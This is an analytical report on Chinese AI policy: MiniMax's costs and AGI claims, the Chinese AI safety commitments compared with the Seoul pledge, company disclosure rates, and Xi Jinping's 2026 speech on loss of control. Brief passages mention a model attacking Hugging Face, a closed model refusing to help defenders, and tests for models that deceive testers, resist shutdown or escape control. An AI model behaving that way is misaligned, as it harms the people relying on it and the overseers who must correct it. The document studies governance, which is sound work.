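Suppose a million tokens cost 10 yuan in 2024 and 1 yuan in 2025. A conversation that used 5,000 tokens in 2024 would cost 0.05 yuan. An agent that used 2 million tokens in 2025 would cost 2 yuan, or 40 times as much, even though the price per token fell by 90%. The table compares three sizes of agent task with the 2024 conversation. The last column assumes that the price falls tenfold again and the agent uses no more tokens.

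| Tokens used by the agent | Increase in tokens | Cost after one tenfold price fall | Cost after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 times | 20 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 2 million | 400 times | 40 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 5 million | 1,000 times | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |

So even if both of Yan's price drops happen, the agent still costs more than the old conversation did. These multiples may be somewhat too high, because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step and developers often charge less for repeated text.

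Yan could fairly answer that the agent does far more. If it saves someone an afternoon's work, 2 yuan is a bargain, and anyone who only wants to chat now pays a tenth of the old price. AI is becoming cheaper for a given piece of work, but keeping up with how other people use it is not necessarily becoming cheaper, which matters if AI is to be for everyone. Yan expected people to use AI more often and for harder problems, and he thought total use of computing power would keep growing.

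Prices also depend on how much money developers are willing to lose. TechNode placed Yan's forecast in the context of a price war in China, where custom AI projects that sold for more than 10 million yuan in 2023 were selling for as little as 200,000. Better algorithms probably explain only part of that fiftyfold drop.

It is unclear from the 2026 evidence whether the second tenfold fall in cost that Yan forecast took place. In January he said that MiniMax's M2 model cost a tenth as much as top models with similar results in programming and tool use. M2 has 230 billion parameters but activates only 10 billion at a time. In February, the company described a later version, M2.5, as the first frontier model whose users need not worry about cost. Both statements compare MiniMax with its competitors, but Yan's forecast was about how the cost of leading models would change over time.

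He made a bolder claim about the cost of building AI. TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) quotes him as saying that the cost of training a single model is nearly fixed, because models grow only as fast as chips do. The amount of computation in training is roughly

computation ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens in its training data. If chips become twice as fast and N doubles while D stays the same, training takes as long as before on the same number of chips. But developers usually give a larger model more data as well. If D also doubles, so does the training time.

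Yan thought this hardly mattered for the moment, because models had barely grown in size in a year and a half. Users dislike slow models, so developers were trying to balance size and speed. StepFun, by contrast, had bet on a trillion parameters as the threshold for AGI. The extra computing power was going into research instead. Since research also takes good ideas, Yan concluded that companies with little computing power were catching up, and that AI did not have to remain an expensive industry.

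Investors, however, were in effect covering much of the cost of MiniMax's AI. The company reportedly raised $600 million when it went public in January 2026, and by July it wanted another $2 billion for its work on frontier AI, according to Shen (2026), in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*. In the first half of the year it had revenue of $116.6 million and an adjusted net loss of $293 million, or about $2.50 lost for every dollar of revenue.

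Its sales were growing fast, though. Annualized revenue in August was more than $800 million, or about $67 million for the month, compared with an average of $19 million a month in the first half. 杨 (2026) reported in *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* that Yan plans to turn a profit by making models cheaper to run rather than by raising prices. But he also wants to spend the savings on more reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running a model repeatedly, so the company's total spending might not fall. He told Burns that MiniMax might one day have the world's largest system for reinforcement learning.

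### What it would mean for everyone to own AGI

Yan closed the speech with AGI, which he did not define. Published versions of the speech differ on how certain AGI is and whether it should belong to everyone. In MiniMax's English text, he believes that AGI "will become a reality", but his next thought begins "If AGI is achieved". TMTPost has him saying that it "will definitely be realized". In the English text, he also says that companies build AGI together with their users and that it "should belong to all of us". In TMTPost's version, AGI will "serve the broader public", which is a much smaller promise because AGI could serve the public and still belong to a company's shareholders.

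Yan's later remarks support both readings. In January 2026 he told Global Times that AGI was bound to be infrastructure for all humanity, but he was explaining why MiniMax had sold its products abroad from the start. In November he said that AGI was too important to belong to any one company, country or organisation. He argued that users, developers and researchers had all helped the models grow and should share in the resulting abilities. This argument about fairness would also apply to people whose writing went into the training data, though DoNews does not report him mentioning them.

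So far MiniMax has mainly shared copies of its models. Anyone may download the weights, but few people own a computer that can run a model with 230 billion parameters. Businesses and governments can run one, and Yan recommends that they do so to keep control of their data. By August 2026 business services brought in more than 80 percent of MiniMax's revenue, although the company had counted over 212 million individual users by the start of the year.

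On 10 July 2026, a week before that year's conference, Yan told his staff that he would take no salary until MiniMax achieved AGI. He also pledged 5 percent of the company from his own shares, with 4 percent going to employees who stay for the long term and 1 percent to a fund for open-source developers. The share price had fallen 80 percent from its peak, and early investors had just become free to sell, so he had good reason to show confidence. Giving up a salary costs a founder with a large shareholding fairly little. The shares are a more serious commitment, but only 1 percent of the company would go to people outside it, and ordinary users would get nothing.

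### What Yan left out

MiniMax's English text of the speech, which the company presents as the full transcript, contains nothing about misuse, accidents or loss of control. Reports of Yan's interviews in January and November 2026 don't mention him raising these risks either. He may simply have answered the questions he got, since Global Times asked about chips, talent and a possible AI bubble, and Burns asked about costs and competition. His researchers do discuss safety, and the recording that Labenz published includes five and a half minutes with Song on alignment, safety and feedback.

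The omission matters most for his idea of ownership. On the podcast, Yan said AI will count as AGI when it can develop new theories and new scientific breakthroughs depend mainly on it. A system that good at chemistry or biology could also help someone make a weapon. If MiniMax had already published the system's weights, it could not stop people from removing the safeguards or take the model back.

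Yan has promised to keep publishing MiniMax's models "until AGI is achieved". He may only have meant that the company will never give up on openness. Taken literally, though, the promise ends when the company reaches AGI. Stopping there would be safer, but people could not then download the system he most wants them to own. His reasons for openness are that it brings in business, useful feedback and outside help with research, which don't settle whether MiniMax should publish AGI itself.

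## The safety commitments signed by Chinese AI companies

Yan Junjie left safety out of his 2025 speech, but his company, MiniMax, was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release and tell the public about the models' limits. They did not promise to hold back a model that turned out to be too dangerous, as a mostly Western group of companies had done in Seoul in May 2024.

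### Who signed and who did not

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the signatories under their legal names, some of which are hard to recognise in translation. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax and "Beijing Zero One Everything" is the start-up 01.AI. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The other main model developers that signed are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlytek and Zhipu. The remaining signatories are Ant Group, 4Paradigm, the image-recognition company Megvii, the cybersecurity company 360, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom.

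Moonshot AI, StepFun and Baichuan are not on the list of signatories. Moonshot and StepFun were the start-ups whose founders had talked most about scaling models up to AGI. Their absence may not be significant, because the list is headed as the "first" companies to sign and the organisers may not have approached everyone.

By the 2025 conference, five more companies had joined, according to Concordia AI. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. This raised the number of signatories from 17 to 22, but none of the missing start-ups had joined.

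Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek remained a signatory. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes it as conspicuously absent from the "second round" of commitments in July 2025, while Concordia AI counts the five new signatories in addition to the original 17, including DeepSeek. The disagreement may come from how the organisers issued the new version. The opening paragraph presents the document as a project of CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions, and no company's signature appears under the text. A company could therefore remain on the list of signatories without signing the new version.

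### CAICT and CnAISDA

CAICT does most of the work on the commitments. It is the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which published their first version, and CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. The industry ministry oversees CAICT and guides the alliance. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that this backing gives the commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. However, the power to keep a model off the market belongs to the internet regulator, which has no stated role in the commitments.

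CnAISDA came later. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. After Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Britain and the United States founded safety institutes, experts with good foreign contacts worked on a Chinese counterpart. They launched it in Paris in February 2025, alongside another international summit.

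CnAISDA is better described as a "network", the last word of its Chinese name, than as an "association". It joins existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, so the government did not have to choose one of them as the national safety institute. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not seem designed to test models itself. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers reported that it still had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own. It lacks the means to check whether 22 companies keep their commitments, though CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory have people who test models.

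At CnAISDA's three-hour plenary in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, CAICT released the new version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), together with Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and another institute under the industry ministry. In the Chinese text, self-discipline is the key to winning the trust of society, while in the English text it is a foundation for winning the trust of "the international community". CAICT said in its announcement that foreign colleagues at the conference had praised the pledge highly.

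### What each commitment requires

The first five commitments are essentially the same in both versions. The table lists all seven as of July 2025. The last column gives the kind of evidence that would convince an outsider, which the commitments do not specify.

| Commitment | What companies promise | What would show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation | A leader responsible for safety, a specialist team, "risk baselines", suitable measures for open-source releases | The leader's name, the baselines in writing, and a case in which the team delayed or changed a release |
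| II. Testing | Red-teaming before every release or update | The tests, dates and results for each version |
| III. Data | Checks for tampering with training data; encryption and access controls for business data | An outside security audit |
| IV. Infrastructure | Regular attempts to break into their own systems; an emergency plan | Records of the faults found and how quickly staff fixed them |
| V. Transparency | Disclosure of safety practices and of each model's uses, limits and risks | Documents published when a model comes out |
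| VI. Frontier safety | Research, published findings, and prevention of abuse in high-risk situations | Studies and test results on named dangers |
| VII. International exchange | Participation in dialogues, shared experience, public education | Test methods or incident reports that foreign developers can use |

In Commitment II, red-teaming means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The text directs companies towards the safety and reliability of their models in industry, education, health care, finance and law. A company could meet the commitment by checking whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice, without checking whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Singer describes the red-teaming in the Chinese pledge as a search for severe threats, but this gives the pledge too much credit, because Commitment II names no severe threats.

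None of the seven commitments sets a point at which a company must stop. The risk baselines in Commitment I come closest, but each company chooses its own, and the Chinese text requires only that they suit "actual needs" ("realistic" in the English version). A company could therefore set a baseline that its current model already meets. The pledge also does not specify what should happen if a model falls short. A developer that tested a model, found a serious fault and released it anyway would still have met the wording of Commitment II.

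### The rewritten sixth commitment and the new seventh

In 2024, Commitment VI committed companies to researching the risks of new applications, such as AI agents and robots. Its examples of risks were bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements".

In the 2025 version, companies now promise to prevent frontier risks as well as study them. It focuses on the *abuse* of AI systems "in frontier fields" and "in high-risk scenarios" but defines neither phrase. Yu Xiaohui warned about weapons at the same plenary, which suggests that CAICT had them in mind, but a signatory could equally well treat fraud as its high-risk scenario.

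Concordia AI notes that the rewrite dropped agents and robots. It also dropped the reference to uncontrollable elements, the only wording in either version that came close to addressing loss of control. Unlike abuse, loss of control doesn't require a person with bad intentions. It can begin with an ordinary assignment, as Hinton had argued that morning. The general promise to prevent "safety and security risks in frontier fields" may still cover loss of control, but it would be hard to accuse a company of breaking that promise by ignoring the subject.

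The omission may reflect what the pledge's sponsors thought urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a safety report by a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, which published such a report in November 2025. The think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. CnAISDA's founding document went further, calling for early warning thresholds for systems that might cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The pledge that CnAISDA released five months later contained no thresholds.

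Commitment VII, the new one, is about international exchange. Companies promise to join global discussions of AI safety and share what they have learned about finding, assessing and preventing risks. They also promise public education and training to narrow the gap in AI skills between countries, which echoes the Action Plan published the same day. This is the easiest commitment to keep, since sending someone to a conference arguably satisfies it. It would be much more useful if companies told foreign rivals about dangerous behaviour they had found in their own models.

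### The 43 practices

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the pledge. By the July conference, it had published short summaries of 43 common practices on a new website, grouped under the original six commitments. Concordia AI judged the summaries relatively generic, with little detail on what any individual company was doing.

Such a list can help a company setting up its first safety team learn what others do. It is poor evidence of compliance, because a practice common among the signatories may still be missing at any one of them. To check Commitment II, for instance, an outsider would need to know which model a company had tested and when, what the company had looked for, and how often the model had failed.

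CAICT seems to have recognised the gap. In July 2025 it announced that it would work with the signatories on disclosure and on testing to verify that they were carrying out the pledge. It already had a suitable set of tests, the AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched in 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT overhauled the benchmark in February 2026 and extended it to frontier risks. CAICT also runs safety assessments that companies can register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT invites companies to register but does not require them to, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away.

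Official testing also still covers more ordinary risks. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began work on another safety benchmark for large models, which addresses problems such as leaked data and invented answers, as Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

### The comparison with Seoul

In May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu, the only Chinese company. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, so three Chinese companies have signed both this pledge and the Chinese one. The table compares the Chinese text of 2025 with the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

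| | Seoul | China |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company decides when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explains how it decided and gives examples | Each company sets its own "risk baselines" |
| Halting | No further development or release if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Nothing |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release, with no outside testers required |
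| Disclosure | A published safety framework by February 2025, reports on how the company applies it, and more detail for governments | Safety practices and each model's uses, limits and risks, with no deadline |
| Open source | Nothing specific | Suitable safety measures |
| Data and infrastructure | Protection for unreleased model weights | Detailed measures for training data, customers' data and computer systems |

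Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can guide a beginner through most of the work of making a nerve agent, and the developer cannot train this ability out. Under the Seoul text, the developer should already have written down whether that risk is intolerable. If it is, the developer must not release the model or develop it further. Under the Chinese text, the developer must have tested the model and should warn the public of the risks. Its promise to prevent abuse in high-risk situations might be a reason to hold the model back, but the developer would have to decide that for itself.

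Singer noticed that some of the wording in the two texts is identical and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese pledge. In his view, Chinese institutions often prepare to join an international effort by launching a domestic version in the party's vocabulary. He suggests that the drafters left out red lines because the government wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to appear to be over-regulating a few years after its crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but it is his inference, and the companies may also have objected to red lines.

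The Seoul pledge is also voluntary and has its own loopholes. Companies choose their own thresholds, may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and may withhold sensitive commercial information. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their promises. By November 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had published safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

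Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will stop when it should. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades developers, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Still, the Seoul text gives critics a definite commitment to check. Someone who thinks Zhipu has broken its word can point to a missing document and a date, while a complaint about the Chinese pledge soon becomes an argument about what "realistic" means.

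### What the companies published

In its 2025 report on AI safety in China, Concordia AI found that three of 13 developers had published details of their safety evaluations. The report covered May 2024 to June 2025, so signatories had only about six months to act on the pledge before that period ended.

The research firm SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). All nine except Moonshot and StepFun had signed the pledge.

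| SemiAnalysis's finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result published for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The figures probably make the signatories look worse than they are. Many of the models were released before the pledge existed. Developers also publish models in many sizes and variants, and a company may reasonably test the largest version and not report on the smaller ones. The companies could also have run tests in private. But private tests don't help customers compare models, and 22 of the 31 published results appeared after the model was already available.

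A company can withhold its test results without clearly breaking the pledge. Commitment II requires tests and Commitment V requires disclosure of a model's limits and risks, but neither requires the company to publish the results. A line in a service agreement warning that the model may make mistakes could be enough to satisfy Commitment V. The low count therefore reflects how little the companies promised as much as whether they kept their promises.

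There is some direct evidence on Commitment VI. The think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority also tested AI models that write code, and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. But research has grown. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The research groups are concentrated in universities, so the companies can take only part of the credit.

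### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Since 2025 Concordia AI has also tested models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It tracks cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that the platform was built because developers' assessments of their own models are neither standardised nor independently verified, and one-off tests by outsiders cannot show how risks change over time.

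Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 but safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its report on AI safety in China on 14 July and launched a second version of its platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July. According to the newsletter, its risk indices had risen severalfold by August, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

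Better safeguards and higher risk can go together. As a simplified illustration, multiply the share of dangerous tasks a model is able to do by the share of dangerous requests it fails to refuse:

risk = ability × (1 − refusal rate)

A model that can do 20 percent of the tasks and refuses 70 percent of the requests scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A successor that can do 60 percent and refuses 80 percent scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, twice as much, even though it refuses more often. Zhou Bowen warns about this imbalance in his 45-degree law. Because of it, a company can truthfully report progress on safety while an outside monitor reports growing danger.

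The likelihood of a catastrophe also depends on who uses the models, what else they would need to do harm, and how well others can defend themselves, so a severalfold rise in an index does not mean that a catastrophe has become several times more likely. Concordia AI has a stake in the subject, but it tests American and Chinese models by the same methods, which makes national bias easier to spot.

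### What changed in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 several developers went further than the pledge requires. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column for Bloomberg, lists the main steps:

- Tencent published an 81-page *system card*, a document on a model's abilities, risks and tests, for its Hy4 model. It included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
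- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM 5.3, which it did in stages.
- Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

Tencent's card is the most useful of these for outsiders, because they can check and criticise it. It also goes beyond Commitment II, which leaves testing entirely to the company. DeepSeek chose to examine loss of control, a subject that Commitment VI no longer covered. An assessment that a developer pays for is less independent than one that a regulator orders, but the developer can give the assessor better access to the model than an outsider would get.

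Zhipu's staged release gives the company more time to find faults while it can still correct them. The delay doesn't help if the company finds a dangerous ability and publishes the weights anyway. Moonshot's limits on cyber misuse may be more durable if they come from removing knowledge and skills rather than teaching the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to train the abilities back in.

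Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed is the hardest to interpret. It protects the model's safeguards, but it also protects sales, as Robin Li said of Baidu's closed models in 2024. Alibaba may well have had both reasons in mind.

The pledge explains little of this. Moonshot never signed it, and Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had signed nearly two years earlier. Stronger models, concern abroad and pressure from Beijing are more likely causes. Thorbecke cites official plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a new version of the government-backed safety framework, released in September 2026, that explicitly includes loss of control. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. Commitment I had called for a specialist team in 2024. ByteDance may already have had a smaller one, but the new department suggests that the company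 still had work to do on this commitment after signing.

### Voluntary promises and existing law

The argument against the pledge is that companies were promising to do what the law already required. China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information require them to protect their systems and their users' data, which covers much of Commitments III and IV. The internet regulator's compulsory content tests cover part of Commitment II. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised Chinese companies for some safety practices, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, but domestic regulation requires those practices, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do voluntarily.

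The pledge goes beyond the law's content tests and data-protection duties by asking companies to check whether their models would help with weapons, appoint someone to answer for AI safety, and take precautions before publishing a model's weights. It also covers research and international exchange. But its specific clauses mostly repeat the law. Companies promise to encrypt data, control access to it and try to break into their own systems, while their promises about open models and frontier risks refer only to "appropriate" measures and "potential" dangers.

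Supporters of voluntary pledges can reply that nobody yet knows how to write a good law on frontier risks. Tests change every few months, so a law that fixed them could soon be useless or stop companies from trying something better. A pledge lets companies experiment first, and it can apply across borders more easily than a law. Singer hoped in early 2025 that companies in China and the West could agree on common practices while their governments were making no progress, and three Chinese companies did sign the Seoul text.

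China also has a precedent for turning promises into rules. In 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and drafted an industry self-discipline pledge. According to Singer, these recommendations became the basis for binding regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happens again, the vagueness of the 2024 text would matter less, because its main use would have been to get companies used to the idea.

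Lawmakers have moved slowly. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A standards body also issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly. The planned law on the life cycle of AI is the better opportunity for binding rules. Its drafters could fairly easily require a named safety leader and testing before release, since the main developers have already promised both. To go further, they would have to decide which test results should keep a model off the market, which the companies' pledge does not specify.

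## The 2026 conference: Xi Jinping on loss of control, and what company leaders said

Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference on 17 July with a speech that mentioned loss of control, a danger that the companies' safety pledge does not name. Chinese companies look to political leaders' speeches for guidance, so the following week is a reasonable test of whether a warning from the top of the state changes what company leaders say in public. Most of the company leaders quoted that week discussed a different part of the speech.

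### What Xi said

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four recommendations, on open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. On risk, he said countries should take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously. He called on them to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent abuse, and keep AI "always under human control".

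Xi gave no examples of either kind of risk. In the Chinese text, "inherent" is *neisheng* (内生), "arising from within", and "secondary" is *yansheng* (衍生), "derived". An inherent risk is presumably a fault in the system itself, such as a tendency to invent facts or resist correction. A secondary risk would then be a consequence of using AI, such as unemployment.

Xi mentioned loss of control, *shikong* (失控), near the end. In the official English version, he calls on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advances. In the Chinese, he says that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly people must improve those measures. This ties precaution to the speed of progress, much as Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law does, and the English weakens the link. In the same sentence, he calls for regulators to judge precisely how far to go, which a company could take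 as a promise not to overregulate.

China had raised this idea before. According to the MIRI memo, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it. Xi instead compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop both fast and steadily.

Xi discussed open source in his remarks on innovation, not in those on risk. He encouraged it without conditions and did not address how to keep control of a model that anyone can download. In his remarks on risk, he also objected to "overstretching" national security. Fortune (2026) featured that objection prominently and linked it to American-led restrictions on China's access to advanced technology.

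Xi's concrete promises were all about development. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI application centres with six international groups, and bring its MAZU weather-warning system to 30 countries. The part on safety had no numbers, deadlines or named institutions. He didn't mention AGI, and he addressed his requests to countries rather than companies.

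### Whether he was worried about alignment

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, considers this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she notes that he gave a similar warning in January, but about future technologies in general. She doubts that his speech or other official signals show concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it.

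One reason is that "control" is ambiguous in Chinese AI policy. Another is an essay that the party's main theoretical journal published the day before the speech. Arcesati reads the essay as leaning towards a broad idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power. In that sense, a society could lose control of perfectly obedient AI by letting it make too many decisions. She sees one hint in the other direction, that "inherent" risks might include flaws in how developers design their models.

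Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the speech. Lu says that in earlier speeches, leaders left safety until the end or mentioned it briefly in a list. This time Xi gave safety a prominent place, and he had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days before. When Chinese models lagged, officials thought regulating applications was enough and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Lu leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic, and points out that China still places only modest requirements on those models.

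Lu and Arcesati can both be right, because a leader may pay more attention to a danger without thinking of it as a failure of alignment. MIRI goes further and presents the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control, but its quotation omits the words about precise regulation, which makes Xi sound more single-minded than he was. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the report by Graylin and colleagues, translates the two kinds of risk as "internal" and "external" and finds that they overlap with Western worries about misalignment and misuse. "External" is a loose translation, though, since a derived risk such as unemployment can arise without anyone misusing the system.

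The disagreement matters to companies because it affects what regulators might ask them to test. If Xi meant misalignment, developers should check whether a model deceives its testers or resists being switched off. If he meant the erosion of human judgement, they may need to limit which decisions people can hand over to AI. If he meant ordinary technical failure, reliability tests and an emergency plan would be enough. Xi's words in July fit all three readings. The government-backed safety framework, revised that September, explicitly covers loss of control but does not show which he meant.

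Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects new rules to require more testing of models' abilities before release and to set stricter limits on what companies may release. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) adds that the limits could extend to the distribution of open weights. Schaefer thinks Xi ranks stability above any near-term gain and is not rushing to build the most advanced model. Her forecast doesn't depend on exactly what he fears, since a regulator could require the same tests for several reasons.

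### What company leaders took from the speech

Xu Li of SenseTime said the same day that Xi's remarks on openness and solidarity had deeply inspired him, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). He said SenseTime planned to take its tested products and its experience in training people to more countries. He did not mention Xi's passage on risk. The newspaper reported Xi's call for human control but left out his sentence on loss of control.

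The article also quoted Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, but only on China's institutional advantages in promoting AI for good. Zeng has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In April 2026, according to MIRI, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Xu may also have had worries that he did not share with Global Times, a state newspaper, or that it did not print.

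*Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026), an article for the news outlet Yicai, gives a broader sample of views, collected from nearly 30 Chinese and foreign business leaders on the opening day. None of its 27 statements mentions AGI or loss of control, and only about six touch on safety, security or governance. The Chinese leaders most often discussed embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

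Jiang Xu, the founder of Light Robotics, came closest to discussing AGI. He said that foundation models now needed to match and surpass human abilities in the physical world. He also used the word "alignment", but for a stage of robot development between pre-training and deployment. Yang Zaifei of Haizhi Technology wanted the industry to stop chasing larger models and learn to "master and steer" them, but was talking about productivity rather than control.

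The most specific safety proposal came from Tony Li, whose company, Keenon Robotics, makes delivery and cleaning robots. He wanted the new World AI Cooperation Organization to host a system for assessing the safety of humanoid robots, with separate entry standards for different settings. Robots falling on customers are a real hazard, but Li also said that standards would help China turn its early start, which Keenon shares, into leadership of global standard-setting.

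Zhipu told Peng and colleagues that true security comes from openness rather than isolation. This fits Xi's support for open source and his complaint about national security, as well as Zhipu's business of publishing models. Some evidence also supports it. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Loke recounts that when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face soon after the conference, defenders turned to Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 because a closed American model had refused to help them. But attackers can download the same model, so openness improves security only if it helps defenders more than attackers.

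Zhipu was the only leading developer of large language models in Yicai's survey, and most of the other companies sell robots, software or industrial services. A company that makes delivery vans, for example, has little reason to discuss superintelligence, regardless of what Xi says. The survey is therefore good evidence about the wider industry, but not about the few companies that might build a superintelligent system.

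Yin Qi, chairman of StepFun, one of those companies, spoke on the main stage about agents in physical machines, operating systems built around models, and better hardware, according to the organisers' press release, GlobeNewswire's *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026). He predicted that engineers, designers and researchers would each have their own agents and that one person could do the work of a team. The technology site Leikeji objected that an employer might then ask why it still needed the team. Neither account mentions Yin discussing AGI or human control, though both are brief.

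Officials and scientists were more willing to discuss safety. At the main forum, Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry, promised a trial of ethics reviews for AI, faster work on standards, and open-source models for the world, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The two chip executives quoted in the article talked about industrial demand and cooperation between companies. Yoshua Bengio went furthest, calling for mandatory safety verification. Scholars at Fudan University released a report on AI ethics with a section on risk in "the Age of Superintelligence".

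Chinese company leaders do discuss AGI at other events. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted leading figures from four of the main developers at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). A meeting of model developers suits the subject better than a trade fair full of customers and ministers.

Xi's speech raised a concern about loss of control but did not give companies a test to run or a feature to remove. A rule that took effect on 15 July was more specific. It covers AI services that imitate human personalities, and it bans virtual partners for minors and any attempt to make users emotionally dependent, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba responded by disabling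 features that let users create custom personas.

The speech may also have needed more time to have an effect. Keynotes are usually ready well before the opening day, and Tencent, DeepSeek and others took their most visible safety steps only that autumn. Xi's speech may have contributed to those steps, though the companies also faced other pressures.

### Why the launch of Kimi K3 mattered

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, and said it would publish the weights. The American news site Axios wrote that the model had "erased America's AI lead". At Moonshot's modest stand in Shanghai, visitors could win free tokens by following the company on social media. The researcher Samm Sacks writes in DigiChina's forum that an employee there said this was "the next DeepSeek moment". DigiChina's editors describe the timing as "seemingly coordinated" with the conference,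 but nobody in the forum offers evidence of who coordinated it.

The launch was a powerful example of the open-source development Xi supports. It also showed that this support is hard to reconcile with his call for control, because even a government cannot recall published weights. How much this matters depends on what K3 can do.

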